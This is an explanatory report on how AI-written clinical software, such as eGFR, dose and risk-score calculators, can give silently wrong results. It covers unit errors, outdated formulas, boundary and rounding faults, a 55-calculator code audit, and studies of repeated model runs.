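# Unverified AI-generated code in clinical software: silent errors, missing validation and testing before use

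## Clinical software and who now writes it

Clinical software is software whose output or stored data can affect a patient's care. It includes hospital record systems as well as small tools, such as a web page that calculates a drug dose from body weight or a spreadsheet that scores risk before an operation. Until recently, people who could program wrote most of it. Language models, AI systems trained on text and code, can now write a working program from a description in ordinary English, and clinicians with no programming training have begun to make their own. Many of these programs work as intended, but a program can run smoothly and still give a wrong answer, and someone who cannot read code has few ways of noticing.

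### One small calculator

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as written. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple program that a clinician made for personal use in an eye clinic. Patients with some retinal diseases need repeated eye injections, and the clinician lengthens or shortens the gap between them by two to four weeks at a time, keeping it between four and sixteen weeks. Patients miss appointments and busy clinics postpone them, so the clinician first has to work out how long it has actually been since the last injection. The program has two date boxes, the second preset to today, and shows the time between the two dates in weeks and days.

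A specification is a written statement of what the software must do, including how it handles units, limits and missing values. For this calculator, it might require the program to show whole weeks plus leftover days, reject a second date that comes before the first, and leave the result blank while either box is empty. A test runs the program on an input whose right answer is already known from another source. Counting on a paper calendar gives 45 days from 2 March to 16 April 2026, so the screen should show six weeks and three days. Programmers call the independent source of the answer, here the paper calendar, a test oracle.

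A software fault is a mistake in the instructions. Some faults stop the program or bring up an error message, but others are silent, so the user doesn't learn that something is wrong. In a version of the calculator where the user types the dates, a British clinician might enter 04/03 for an injection on 4 March, and a program that puts the month first would read it as 3 April. On 13 May, the Screen would show a gap of five weeks and five days instead of ten weeks. Both intervals are within the normal range for this treatment, so the wrong one wouldn't look odd. It is a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to patient harm, because the clinician may use it to schedule the next appointment.

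Verification is checking that the software does what its specification says. Validation is checking that it meets the needs of its users and patients in real use. The calculator could do its arithmetic perfectly and pass verification but still fail validation. Some patients have injections in both eyes on different dates, and a single box for the last injection makes it easy for the clinician to enter the date for the wrong eye. Verification also requires a specification, and a person who builds software by chatting with a language model may never write one, only a series of requests.

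### From a request to code

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose, generating one short piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of the request and everything already written. Programs that subtract one date from another are common in the training data, so a request for a date calculator will usually produce code that works. If the request doesn't specify a detail, such as the order of day and month, the code tends to follow common practice in other people's programs, which may differ from the clinic's.

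*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, describes a loop in which a person states an intention, the model generates code, and the person runs it, checks the result, and then reports an error or asks for a change. Ong and colleagues distinguish three ways of working through this loop.

With a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the user asks for code in conversation, copies it into an editor or a file, runs it and pastes any error message back. This is slow, and the user has to fit the pieces together. Browser platforms such as Lovable and Replit put the conversation, the code and the running program on one screen. They can also set up the parts that users never see, including the server and the database, and publish the result on the internet. Ong and colleagues consider these platforms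 the easiest for beginners. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Devin, plans the work, runs commands and changes many files over many steps on its own. Ong and colleagues think experienced developers get the most from agents, and that anyone using one should consider running it in an isolated environment in case it does something unintended.

Much of this activity is called vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. Used loosely, it covers any software that someone builds by describing it to a language model. In Karpathy's stricter sense, the builder also does not read the code, and accepts or rejects it by how the program behaves. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) separates vibe coding from assisted programming, in which a trained person reviews and tests what the model writes and takes responsibility for it. It borrows a rule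 from the programmer Simon Willison that people should not ship code they could not explain to someone else. Ong and colleagues call the injection calculator vibe coded, but by that standard it is closer to assisted programming, because they went through its code and outputs by hand before anyone used it. A builder who does not read the code loses a chance to spot mistakes and may be unable to predict how the program will fail.

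Projects also differ in whether the finished product uses a language model. The injection calculator is ordinary software with no language model in it, so the same two dates give the same answer every time. *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes a practising physician without formal software training who used AI to build a chatbot for patients to use before a consultation, put it into service and later abandoned it. A model composed the chatbot's answers while patients used it, so those answers could vary. Fixed code is easier to test because a correct result stays correct for the same input, provided nobody changes the code or the systems around it. A fault in fixed code will also recur for every patient whose data trigger it.

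Jun, Ryu and Yoo (2025), in *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model*, noticed that ChatGPT-4 did not always respond the same way to the same request. A clinician who tests one version of the generated code and then requests another has, in effect, a new and untested program.

### What clinicians and researchers have built

The most cited example of speed comes from the laboratory. In *Rapid Development of Omics Data Analysis Applications through Vibe Coding*, Meyer (2025) used Replit to build a website for proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins in biological samples, without writing any of its roughly 1,400 lines of code. It took four prompts, less than ten minutes and $1.96. In the first prompt, Meyer described the layout of the data file and asked for the usual processing steps, statistical tests and charts. The program stopped with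 an error before drawing any charts, so Meyer used the second prompt to report the error and ask for a fix. The other two prompts added a filter for poor samples and made the charts fit for publication.

To check the app, Meyer loaded data from two published studies he had co-written and compared the new charts with the originals, which they matched closely. This is a sound use of a test oracle and would expose any gross fault. A small numerical error, or a fault in an option that neither dataset used, could still go undetected. Meyer warns that without proper tests, such errors could spread through later analyses, and he recommends automatically checking each function against known results. He is a specialist in computational biomedicine who knows what a correct chart looks like, and no patient's treatment depended on the output. Julian (2026), in *Vibe-Reporting Comes to Omics?*, found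 the app impressive but objected to calling it a "platform".

The surgical example is more directly related to patient care. In small-incision lenticule extraction, or SMILE, a laser cuts a thin disc of tissue inside the cornea, and the surgeon removes it to correct short sight. Before entering the patient's glasses prescription into the laser, surgeons adjust it using a nomogram, a formula that each centre fits to its own past results. Jun and colleagues used records of 1,268 eyes from 752 patients at a centre in Seoul. Between March and July 2024, they had ChatGPT-4 derive such formulas and then write a web page to apply them, without doing any coding themselves.

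They set aside 318 of the eyes to test the formulas, and fitted rival formulas with R and SPSS, two standard statistics programs. For the sphere, the main part of the prescription, the average error was about 0.31 dioptres (the unit of lens strength) whichever tool had produced the formula, compared with 0.43 for a simple published rule. For the cylinder, which corrects astigmatism, the simple rule had the smaller average error, 0.18 compared with 0.25. The cylinder comparison is doubtful because they also report a standard deviation of 0.39 and a root mean square error of 0.24 for the simple rule on the same eyes, and the root mean square error cannot be that far below the standard deviation.

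There is decent evidence that ChatGPT-4 did the statistics as well as conventional software, but the evidence on the web page is thinner. Jun and colleagues ran the page in three browsers and confirmed that it worked without errors. Their published prompts specify rounded text boxes, a professional-looking frame, a maximum width of 500 pixels and the units, but set no limits on the values a user may enter. The prompts also specify that the boxes open already filled with the measurements of one eye picked at random from the dataset, so a surgeon who overlooked a box would get a result based partly on somebody else's eye. Jun and colleagues do recommend that the surgeon review and confirm the settings before using them.

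The formulas passed validation in the statistical sense, which means a test on data held back from the fitting. Validating the calculator as clinical software would take more work. Jun and colleagues used old records from a single centre, followed no patients whose surgeons had used the calculator, and advise other centres against using it directly.

The third tool, the Cataract Calendar, is for patients. After cataract surgery, a patient may need up to three kinds of eye drops, each with its own timetable and sometimes a tapering dose, and many lose track. Ong and colleagues cite monitoring studies in which patients took about half their doses. The calendar won a competition at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which had named the problem as a priority in 2024. A user enters which eye had the operation, the date of surgery and whether the patient has diabetes, and the tool produces a month-by-month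 schedule that prints in black and white. Its makers built the prototype in Lovable and have gathered comments from patients. When they described it in April 2026, it had not yet undergone quality checks or the hospital's information governance review, both due before a pilot, and its effect on how reliably patients take their drops had not yet been measured.

*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Aramburu Núñez and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical physicists also used AI to build an application that tracks the radioactive seeds clinicians implant to treat tumours, with a physicist overseeing each stage. *The Future Is Prompted*, a session from the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, teaches people without formal programming training to make healthcare apps this way.

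No survey from 2026 seems to have counted the clinicians who write software with AI. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi list a census as future research, to replace what they call "scattered case reports". The closest figure comes from Paubox's *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026), which surveyed 151 healthcare leaders in July. Clinical staff were building things with AI coding assistants at 38% of their organisations. However, Paubox sells secure email to healthcare organisations, and it admitted only respondents whose organisations already used such assistants. The percentage also counts organisations rather than clinicians, so a hospital where one doctor has written a script counts as much as one where fifty have. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) has a much broader sample of 1,692 US physicians, and 72% of those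 who answered the question use AI for at least one task in their practice. The reported tasks include summarising research, drafting notes and translation, but not writing software.

### The case for letting clinicians build

Ong and colleagues argue from what they call the "long tail" of software needs in medicine. A hospital record system serves thousands of users and cannot suit every clinic, and a problem that takes up a few minutes of one team's day will never attract a commercial developer. The injection calculator, for example, took less than fifteen minutes to build, and they estimate that it saves roughly 30 seconds per patient. If that estimate is right, the time saved matched the building time within thirty patients, not counting the time for checking. In-house tools also tend to go out of date when nobody has the skill to update them, but Wang and colleagues found that team members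 with very little coding experience could modify the seed inventory themselves.

The other argument is about requirements, and it holds even if the hospital later throws the clinician's code away. A clinician who asks an engineer for "a calendar for eye drops" leaves most of the decisions open, but one who builds it soon has to decide what changes for a patient with diabetes or when the surgeon prescribes a different set of drops. Ong and colleagues point out that a working prototype exposes awkward steps and hidden dependencies that a sketch would not, and that professional developers can start from it instead of from a written description. A prototype can also show that an idea is bad before much time or money is spent on it.

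This second argument seems stronger, but it has a limit. Harvard Chan School's *The Hard Part Isn’t Vibe Coding* recounts a discussion in which Heather Mattie, who works on bias in algorithms, observed that people who describe a workflow in plain English may not realise they are building in assumptions about which patients the tool covers or which data fields count. A prototype exposes only the assumptions that somebody thinks to question while using it, and the others stay in the code unnoticed.

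Even advocates do not recommend that clinicians put such prototypes straight into service. John Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital told the same audience, "It's very easy to vibe code a prototype," but called deployment across a hospital a very different matter. Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist who has written software for two decades, says in NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Abridge’s Dr. Michal Nedoszytko on Physicians Who Build Software* that clinicians know the problems at first hand, but that making the software safe still takes engineers. Ong and colleagues would match the checks to the risk, from the builder's own testing for a personal tool to formal validation for anything that patients use. Prototypes sometimes go into use before such checks are done. In the Paubox survey, 80% of organisations had already put AI-assisted tools into service for patients to use directly, though professional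 developers no doubt built some of them.

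## How generated code gives a wrong clinical result without an error message

A computer reports an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as opening a file that does not exist. If it can carry out every instruction, it produces an answer, but it cannot check that answer against what the clinician intended. Researchers face the same problem. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 failures in code from seven language models, but they studied only programs that the computer rejected or that crashed, because those failures come with a diagnostic message. They left out wrong outputs, since recognising one requires a judgement about what the program was supposed to do.

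Suppose a clinician asks a language model for a web page that estimates kidney function from a blood test and shows whether the patient can start metformin, a common diabetes drug. The test measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, so its level rises as the kidneys fail. An equation converts creatinine, age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and recommends against starting it between 30 and 45. A silent error can enter at several points between the request and the displayed result.

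### What the request leaves out

The request does not specify the unit for creatinine. American laboratories report milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), many others use micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. Published functions, which are shared code for others to reuse, also expect different units. In the programming language R, *egfr.ckdepi.cr.2021* treats creatinine as µmol/L unless the user specifies another unit, while Fujii's *CKDEpi2021.creat* expects mg/dL. If the page uses the first function and the clinician types 1.5, meaning mg/dL, the page calculates an eGFR of about 324 for a 60-year-old man. A healthy eGFR is around 100, so most clinicians would notice the error unless the page follows a common laboratory practice and shows every high result as ">90".

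Unit errors can be more dangerous when the conversion factor is small, because the wrong answer looks reasonable. For example, an AI might write a paracetamol calculator that allows 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, from a prompt that didn't mention pounds. If a user enters 44 for a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kg), the calculator gives a dose of 660 mg instead of 300 mg. Many older children weigh 44 kg, so the entry is not obviously invalid.

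A request can also leave out a rule. The paracetamol request includes no maximum dose, so the code calculates 1,350 mg for a 90 kg adolescent, above the usual single adult dose of 1,000 mg. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) documents the same kind of fault in code that language models wrote for construction safety. Uddin had three small models write 450 short programs from requests phrased as if they came from safety managers, foremen and labourers. In one request, a foreman asked whether scaffold planks would break under two men. The program used made-up figures of 180 pounds for each man and 500 pounds for the plank's capacity, and it reported that the planks were safe because 360 is less than 500. US rules require a plank to hold four times the intended load, which would be 1,440 pounds in this case.

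Programs contained made-up site values more often when the requests were vaguer: 65% of the time for managers, 82% for foremen and 87% for labourers. These percentages do not show how often a model would invent values unprompted, because Uddin had told the models to fill in realistic test values for anything missing, and the labourers' requests left out key figures by design. Even so, the scaffold program would have given the foreman a verdict on his own planks based on an invented test value for their strength.

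### Which formula the model supplies

The clinician's request names no equation, so the model has to supply one. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a widely used equation in 2009 that multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In 2021 it replaced that equation with one that leaves race out. Tufts Medicine's *Implementation of 2021 CKD EPI Equations* (2021) reports that a task force advised laboratories to adopt the new equation immediately. The US kidney institute (NIDDK) no longer recommends using race in these equations, according to its *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*.

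The old equation remains in more than a decade of papers, teaching material and code. Even QxMD's medical calculator page, *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)*, still includes it. A model asked for the "CKD-EPI equation" may therefore well produce either version.

The difference between the 2009 and 2021 eGFR equations is easy to miss but can affect treatment. For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 46 and the 2021 equation gives 43. He can start metformin at 46, but the FDA recommends against starting it at 43. For a man of the same age and creatinine who is not Black, the 2009 equation gives 40.

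Some evidence suggests that models recall medical formulas poorly, although it comes from models answering questions, not writing programs. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, gave eight models 1,047 patient notes and asked for a score or laboratory value from each. When the models had to reason without a worked example, at least half of each model's errors came from a wrong equation or rule. Those models are now old, but Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested newer ones on a corrected version of the questions and found that they still mixed up formula versions, including the 2009 and 2021 kidney equations. Adding the formula and its units to the prompt raised one mid-range model's accuracy from 52% to 82%. A model writing a calculator recalls formulas the same way, so a clinician who pastes the current equation into the request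 removes one source of error.

### Boundaries, blanks and misspelt names

Even with the right formula, the code must still handle values at the edge of a category. The FDA's advice covers an eGFR of "30-45", which leaves some doubt about whether a patient at exactly 45 is included. Anyone writing a specification has to settle that question. Without a specification, the patient's category depends on whether the model happened to write "less than 45" or "45 or less".

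A gap between two scoring categories can leave a patient without points they should have. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the risk from bleeding in the upper gut, partly from the patient's haemoglobin. If code gives a man one point for a haemoglobin above 12 g/dL and three points for a value from 10 up to but not including 12, a man at exactly 12 meets neither condition and gets no points for haemoglobin. Krohn-Grimberghe found a real boundary fault in the same score, in code that gave four points instead of six for a blood urea nitrogen of exactly 70 mg/dL. Only patients whose values fall exactly on the boundary get the wrong score, so a program can run for months before one appears.

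A blank box can produce a wrong result because programmers often write conditions with a catch-all. The kidney page might use the female values if the sex box contains "female" and the male values otherwise, so a blank box, an "F" or a misspelling would count as male. A woman of 60 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL should get an eGFR of 40, but for any of these entries the page would give her 53 and show that she can start metformin. A careful programmer would block the calculation until the sex box has a valid entry. Nogueira and colleagues found that generated code often lacks such checks, and only 16% of Uddin's programs had any code for handling bad input. The SMILE web page that ChatGPT-4 wrote even opened with another eye's measurements already in the boxes.

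Some values are missing because staff cannot measure them. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores eye opening, speech and movement, but a patient with a breathing tube cannot speak, so staff record speech as "not testable". If the code gives that entry the lowest mark, an alert patient with a breathing tube gets the same speech score as one who makes no sound because of brain injury. Krohn-Grimberghe also had to correct how the code handled this entry.

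A spelling mistake can cause a silent error. Programs store each fact about a patient under a name and use that name to find it again. In code for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which predicts survival from a patient's long-term illnesses, Krohn-Grimberghe found the name "liver_diease" where it should have been "liver_disease". No record contained the misspelled name, so the program added no points for liver disease. This was correct for patients without the disease, but it made every patient with it appear healthier than they were.

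The misspelling caused no error message because the program checked whether the misspelt name existed and carried on when it did not. Python, the language of this code, also lets a programmer request the value under a name directly, which stops the program if the name does not exist. Checking first is useful for optional information, but it gives the same result for a misspelt name as for a patient with no liver disease.

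### Rounding and what the screen shows

Rounding can make a correct calculation misleading. Suppose a patient's eGFR is 29.6, which is below the limit of 30 for metformin. If the code rounds to a whole number before it checks the limit, it gets 30 and shows no warning. If it checks first and rounds afterwards, the page shows "30" next to a warning about values below 30, and the clinician may dismiss the warning as a mistake.

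Rounding too early can also change a dose. Krohn-Grimberghe found a steroid dose converter that rounded partway through its calculation. The usual equivalence is 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a ratio of 0.0375. Code that rounds this ratio to 0.04 before multiplying would convert 100 mg of hydrocortisone to 4 mg of dexamethasone instead of 3.75 mg.

Other programs leave the user to work out what a number means. Of Uddin's 450 programs, 142 did not clearly state whether the situation was safe, and many of these showed only a number, such as a maximum load. In the research project *AgentMD*, language models wrote more than 2,000 clinical calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a manual check of 100 of them, the most common problem with the explanations of results was that some were missing.

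A plain verdict is easier to read but can hide a faulty calculation. A labourer in Uddin's study asked for a program to check whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The program compared a rail strength of 500 newtons with the weight of a 70 kg worker, 687 newtons, both made-up figures, and correctly reported that the rail was too weak. But it never checked the rail against the fixed US minimum of 890 newtons, so it would have approved the same rail for a worker under 51 kg. Similarly, a metformin page that displays only "can start" gives the clinician no chance to notice a wrong unit or an old equation. Showing the eGFR, the inputs and the name of the equation next to the verdict would help.

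### An audit of 55 medical calculators

Krohn-Grimberghe reported the liver disease misspelling in March 2026, in the most detailed public check of medical calculator code so far. The code comes from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that uses programmed versions of 55 popular calculators from the website MDCalc to generate its reference answers. Every language model tested on the benchmark was therefore graded against this code's output.

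Krohn-Grimberghe compared each of the 55 programs with its clinical source, which was the original publication, MDCalc's documentation or a clinical guideline. The audit also included a set of tests for every calculator, a manual review, and analysis of the code by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It revealed more than 20 errors, which Krohn-Grimberghe sorted into four categories.

| Category | Errors | Example |
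|---|---|---|
| Logic and formulas | 9 | Wrong factor for converting a fentanyl patch into a morphine dose |
| Runtime and implementation | 5 | Misspelt name for liver disease |
| Thresholds and boundaries | 3 | Too few points at a urea nitrogen of exactly 70 mg/dL |
| Precision and rounding | 3 | Rounding partway through a steroid conversion |

The table adds up to 20. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a further error in a program that calculates APACHE II, a score for how ill an intensive care patient is. One part of the program stored severe organ failure and weakened immunity under one name, and another part looked for them under a slightly different one. Both names were spelt correctly, but because they differed, patients never received the points for chronic ill health.

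Large errors were not always easy to notice. The fentanyl factor was 0.13, and Krohn-Grimberghe changed it to 2.4 in line with US guidance from 2022. With the correct factor, a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour counts as 60 mg of morphine a day, but with the old one it counts as about 3 mg. A doctor who relied on the lower figure would badly underestimate how much opioid the patient was already taking. Yet 3 mg is a possible dose, and the program would display it without an error message.

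The code for the Child-Pugh score, which grades the severity of cirrhosis, had two digits swapped in the molecular weight of bilirubin (548.66 instead of 584.66). This makes conversions from µmol/L to mg/dL about 6% too low, which rarely matters. But for a patient with a bilirubin of 35 µmol/L, the code would calculate 1.92 mg/dL instead of 2.05. That is below the cutoff of 2, so the patient would score one point too few.

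Khandekar and colleagues report that they programmed the calculators themselves and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for other tasks, such as finding suitable patient notes and extracting values from them. They do not attribute any of the calculator code to a model, so these errors should not be counted as a language model's. The audit is evidence about calculator code in general, and it suggests that expert authors and peer review do not reliably remove silent errors. It is also indirect evidence about generated code, because models learn to program from public code, including medical calculators with similar faults.

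Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, had already reviewed the collection's questions, asked a board-certified clinician to recheck the doubtful ones, and removed 108 of 1,048 as faulty or out of date. The version Krohn-Grimberghe tested with also had corrected answers. Even so, of the 58 GPT-5.2 answers that were marked wrong on the hardest questions in that version, Krohn-Grimberghe traced 19 to faults in the answer key or the marking. The mismatched names in APACHE II caused ten of the 19.

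Two of the "over 20" errors were broken file paths, which normally stop a program with a message, so they were not silent. Another entry replaced one version of a liver score with a newer one, which is closer to an update than a correction. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone over four weekends, and GPT-5.2 wrote both the corrected code and its tests. A misreading of a clinical source could therefore appear in both, and the test would still pass. The misspelt and mismatched names are the most reliable findings because identifying them requires no clinical judgement.

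### One wrong constant in the kidney equation

Among the logic errors was a single number in the code for the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a value for men of 0.7 that should have been 0.9. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* and NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* both give the equation as:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age (× 1.012 for women)

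Scr is the creatinine level in mg/dL, and κ (kappa) is the level at which the curve changes slope, 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. "Min" means the smaller of the two values in brackets, and "max" means the larger. Below κ, the max term equals 1 and has no effect. The eGFR changes slowly with creatinine in this range, and α determines the rate (−0.241 for women and −0.302 for men). Above κ, the min term equals 1, and the eGFR falls more steeply as creatinine rises.

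For a man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the calculation runs as follows:

- Dividing 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.667, which is above 1, so only the max term matters.
- Raising 1.667 to the power −1.2 gives 0.542.
- Raising 0.9938 to the power 60 gives 0.689.
- Multiplying 142 by 0.542 and 0.689 gives an eGFR of about 53.

With κ wrongly set to 0.7, the first step gives 2.143 and the second gives 0.401. The other numbers stay the same, and the eGFR is about 39.

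The wrong result is 26% too low for every man with a creatinine of 0.9 or more. Both versions of the code use the max term in that range, so dividing the wrong result by the right one cancels out the creatinine, the age and the 142, leaving (0.7/0.9)^1.2, or 0.74. The error shrinks below 0.9, and at 0.7 and below it is 7%. Women are unaffected because 0.7 is the correct value for them.

| Patient aged 60 | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Correct eGFR | eGFR with κ = 0.7 for everyone | Error |
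|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.6 | 111 | 102 | −7% |
| Man | 0.8 | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| Man | 1.5 | 53 | 39 | −26% |
| Man | 2.0 | 38 | 28 | −26% |
| Woman | 1.5 | 40 | 40 | none |

The mistake could change a decision about metformin. The US label, in PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride Prescribing Information*, sets the same limits as the FDA's advice and adds that doctors should reassess treatment if the eGFR of a patient already taking the drug falls below 45. The man with a creatinine of 1.5 has a correct eGFR of 53, which is above every limit, but his doctor would probably not start metformin if the code gave 39. The man with a creatinine of 2.0 has a correct eGFR of 38 and could continue the drug after a reassessment, but his doctor would have to stop it under the label if the code gave 28. The faulty code puts men whose true eGFR is between 45 and about 61 below the limit for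 starting metformin, and those between 30 and about 40 below the limit for taking it at all.

This error leads doctors to withhold a useful drug. The page that treated a blank sex box as male would lead them to give the drug to women whose kidneys are too weak for it. Neither page shows any sign of a fault. An eGFR of 39 is an ordinary result for a 60-year-old man with diabetes, and it is almost exactly the correct result for a woman of the same age with the same creatinine. A builder who tested this calculator only on female patients would find every answer correct.

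## How often generated code is silently wrong

Nobody seems to have counted how many programs give wrong results in a representative sample of those clinicians make with AI. The available error rates come from experiments in which researchers already had an answer to compare the code with, and these rates depend heavily on the task, the model and what the researchers counted as an error.

### One eye-disease study, analysed 18 times

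In the experiment closest to clinicians' own work, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, redo an analysis that Fu had already published with its data and code. The experiment, reported in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, used real patient data on 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital treated for wet age-related macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels damage central vision.

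The researchers used the model in three modes. Chat is the ordinary chatbot, Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork is the most independent and may pick its own programming language and method. In each mode, the model was given three tasks: proposing research questions, writing and carrying out a statistical plan based on a short description, and carrying out a plan the researchers had written. They ran each task three times in each mode, using a fresh session each time, for a total of 27 runs. Nine runs only proposed questions. Of the 18 meant to produce an analysis, one failed completely.

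The first outcome was the time an eye took to reach a score of at least 70 letters on a standard chart. To measure it, the code first had to select the eligible eyes. The published analysis had 5,978, but all six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan, and one Cowork run, got 5,794. Their code used a strict comparison (for example, "more than" instead of "at least"), which dropped 184 eyes that were exactly on a limit. Code for the metformin rule could make the same mistake at an eGFR of exactly 45.

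The headline result, the median time to reach 70 letters, was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, so it did not show whether the code had dropped eyes.

Wu and colleagues also compared hazard ratios, which describe how much a factor speeds up or slows down an outcome. The published ratio for vision at the start was 1.434, meaning that at any point in the follow-up, an eye that began with five more letters was about 43% more likely to reach 70 letters next than an otherwise similar eye.

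| Who wrote the plan | Mode | Eyes included (published: 5,978) | Hazard ratio per five letters (published: 1.434) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chat and Code, six runs | 5,794 in all six | About 1.44 in five; the sixth crashed |
| Claude | Cowork, three runs | 5,978 in two, 5,794 in one | 1.43 in two, 1.33 in one |
| Researchers | Chat and Code, six runs | 5,978 in all six | About 1.43 in three, 1.22 to 1.26 in three |
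| Researchers | Cowork, three runs | 5,978 in one, 5,809 in one; the third failed | 1.43 in one, 1.26 in one; the third failed |

The five runs with a ratio of about 1.44 in the first row reported 1.075 because their code measured the effect of one letter instead of five. The two figures are consistent, since 1.075 to the fifth power is about 1.44. Wu and colleagues mark the result as an error because eye specialists normally use steps of five letters. The arithmetic was correct, but a reader who missed the unit would think that starting vision hardly mattered.

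The ratios between 1.22 and 1.26 are real errors. They came from four of the eight completed runs that followed the researchers' plan, and they suggest that five extra letters raise an eye's chances by about a quarter instead of 43%. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to the code including the number of injections in the formula, even though the plan contained an instruction to leave it out and the reason for doing so. That can't be the whole explanation, because their table lists the same fault in the four runs that gave about 1.43.

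One of the four faulty runs switched from R to Python and split the follow-up into too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the concordance, a measure of how well a formula ranks eyes by outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867 (1 is perfect), so the faulty analysis looked better than the published one. The run also got the effect of starting vision backwards, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time.

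According to the table of individual runs, five of the 17 completed analyses matched the published one on both the number of eyes and the hazard ratio. Requiring both to match is strict, since losing 184 eyes barely changed the results. The count also assumes that the published analysis is correct, which makes it lenient.

Wu and colleagues found that the published analysis was also flawed. Its method assumes that each hazard ratio stays constant throughout follow-up, but several important variables broke that assumption. Its code also ignored that some eyes belonged to the same patient, which usually makes results look more certain than they are. Claude left out the same adjustment, and none of its original runs tested whether the hazard ratios were constant, so a run could reproduce the ratio of 1.434 and still be a poor analysis. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such checks explicitly,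 Claude ran them in 17 of 18 attempts.

This was a small study of one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned. Claude could also recall some of the published results, perhaps with the help of a web search. When asked about the paper without the data, it correctly gave 5,978 eyes and a ratio of 1.43, but its code still produced a count of 5,794.

### Why repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer

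Someone who can't read code might make the same request several times and trust the most common answer. That would have failed in this study, because seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plan gave the same wrong count of 5,794 eyes.

Generating several programs and taking a majority vote helps when their errors are independent. Suppose three programs are each wrong for 10% of patients. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong for only 2.8% of patients (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), so the vote removes most of the errors. The vote removes no errors if all three programs are wrong for the same 10% of patients.

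Programs written by the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, because the model learned from the same examples and tends to fill the gaps in a request the same way each time. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with twelve models and 224 programming contest problems. A majority vote among five programs from the same model gave only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Failures overlapped more for inputs at the edge of the permitted range, where many of the clinical faults also lie. Most of the twelve models were small or old, among them GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

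Stronger models also share mistakes. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, including some using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests and ran each on a million random inputs. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been unrelated.

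Many of the 21 made the same geometry mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but their code used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Programs in different languages and from different companies' agents had this mistake.

Ron and colleagues still recommend voting among several versions of a program. When they combined the programs in threes, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. But some trios still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same inputs.

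Disagreement between runs is more informative. Three Chat runs in the eye study followed the same plan but gave hazard ratios of 1.26, 1.22 and 1.43. Even without seeing the published result, a user could have known that at least two of them were wrong.

### What older models got wrong

The main figure for calculators that doctors might use at the bedside comes from *AgentMD*, which turned the abstracts of medical papers into risk calculators. Reviewers judged the calculation correct in 87.6% of a sample of 100. This figure is dated because the model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

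GPT-4 drafted 24,190 calculators, checked its own drafts against six criteria and kept 2,164, fewer than one in ten. The reviewers sampled only from those 2,164, taking half the sample from the most cited papers, so the result does not measure how often GPT-4's unfiltered drafts were wrong. The remaining 12.4% were not all silent errors either, because the most common problem was a calculator with no working code, which a user would notice.

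A second check in the project comes closer to measuring a silent error rate. The researchers worked out 500 results for patients GPT-4 had made up, either by hand or with an existing online calculator, and 42 of the AI's results (8.4%) were different. They then wrote 100 cases themselves for ten of the calculators, including patients close to a cutoff, and 16% of the results were wrong. Some of these mistakes may have occurred when GPT-4 ran the calculators, not in the calculators themselves.

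The highest published rate of silent errors comes from outside medicine. Uddin collected 450 construction safety programs, of which 384 (85%) ran without crashing. Of those 384, 174 (45%) had faulty safety logic.

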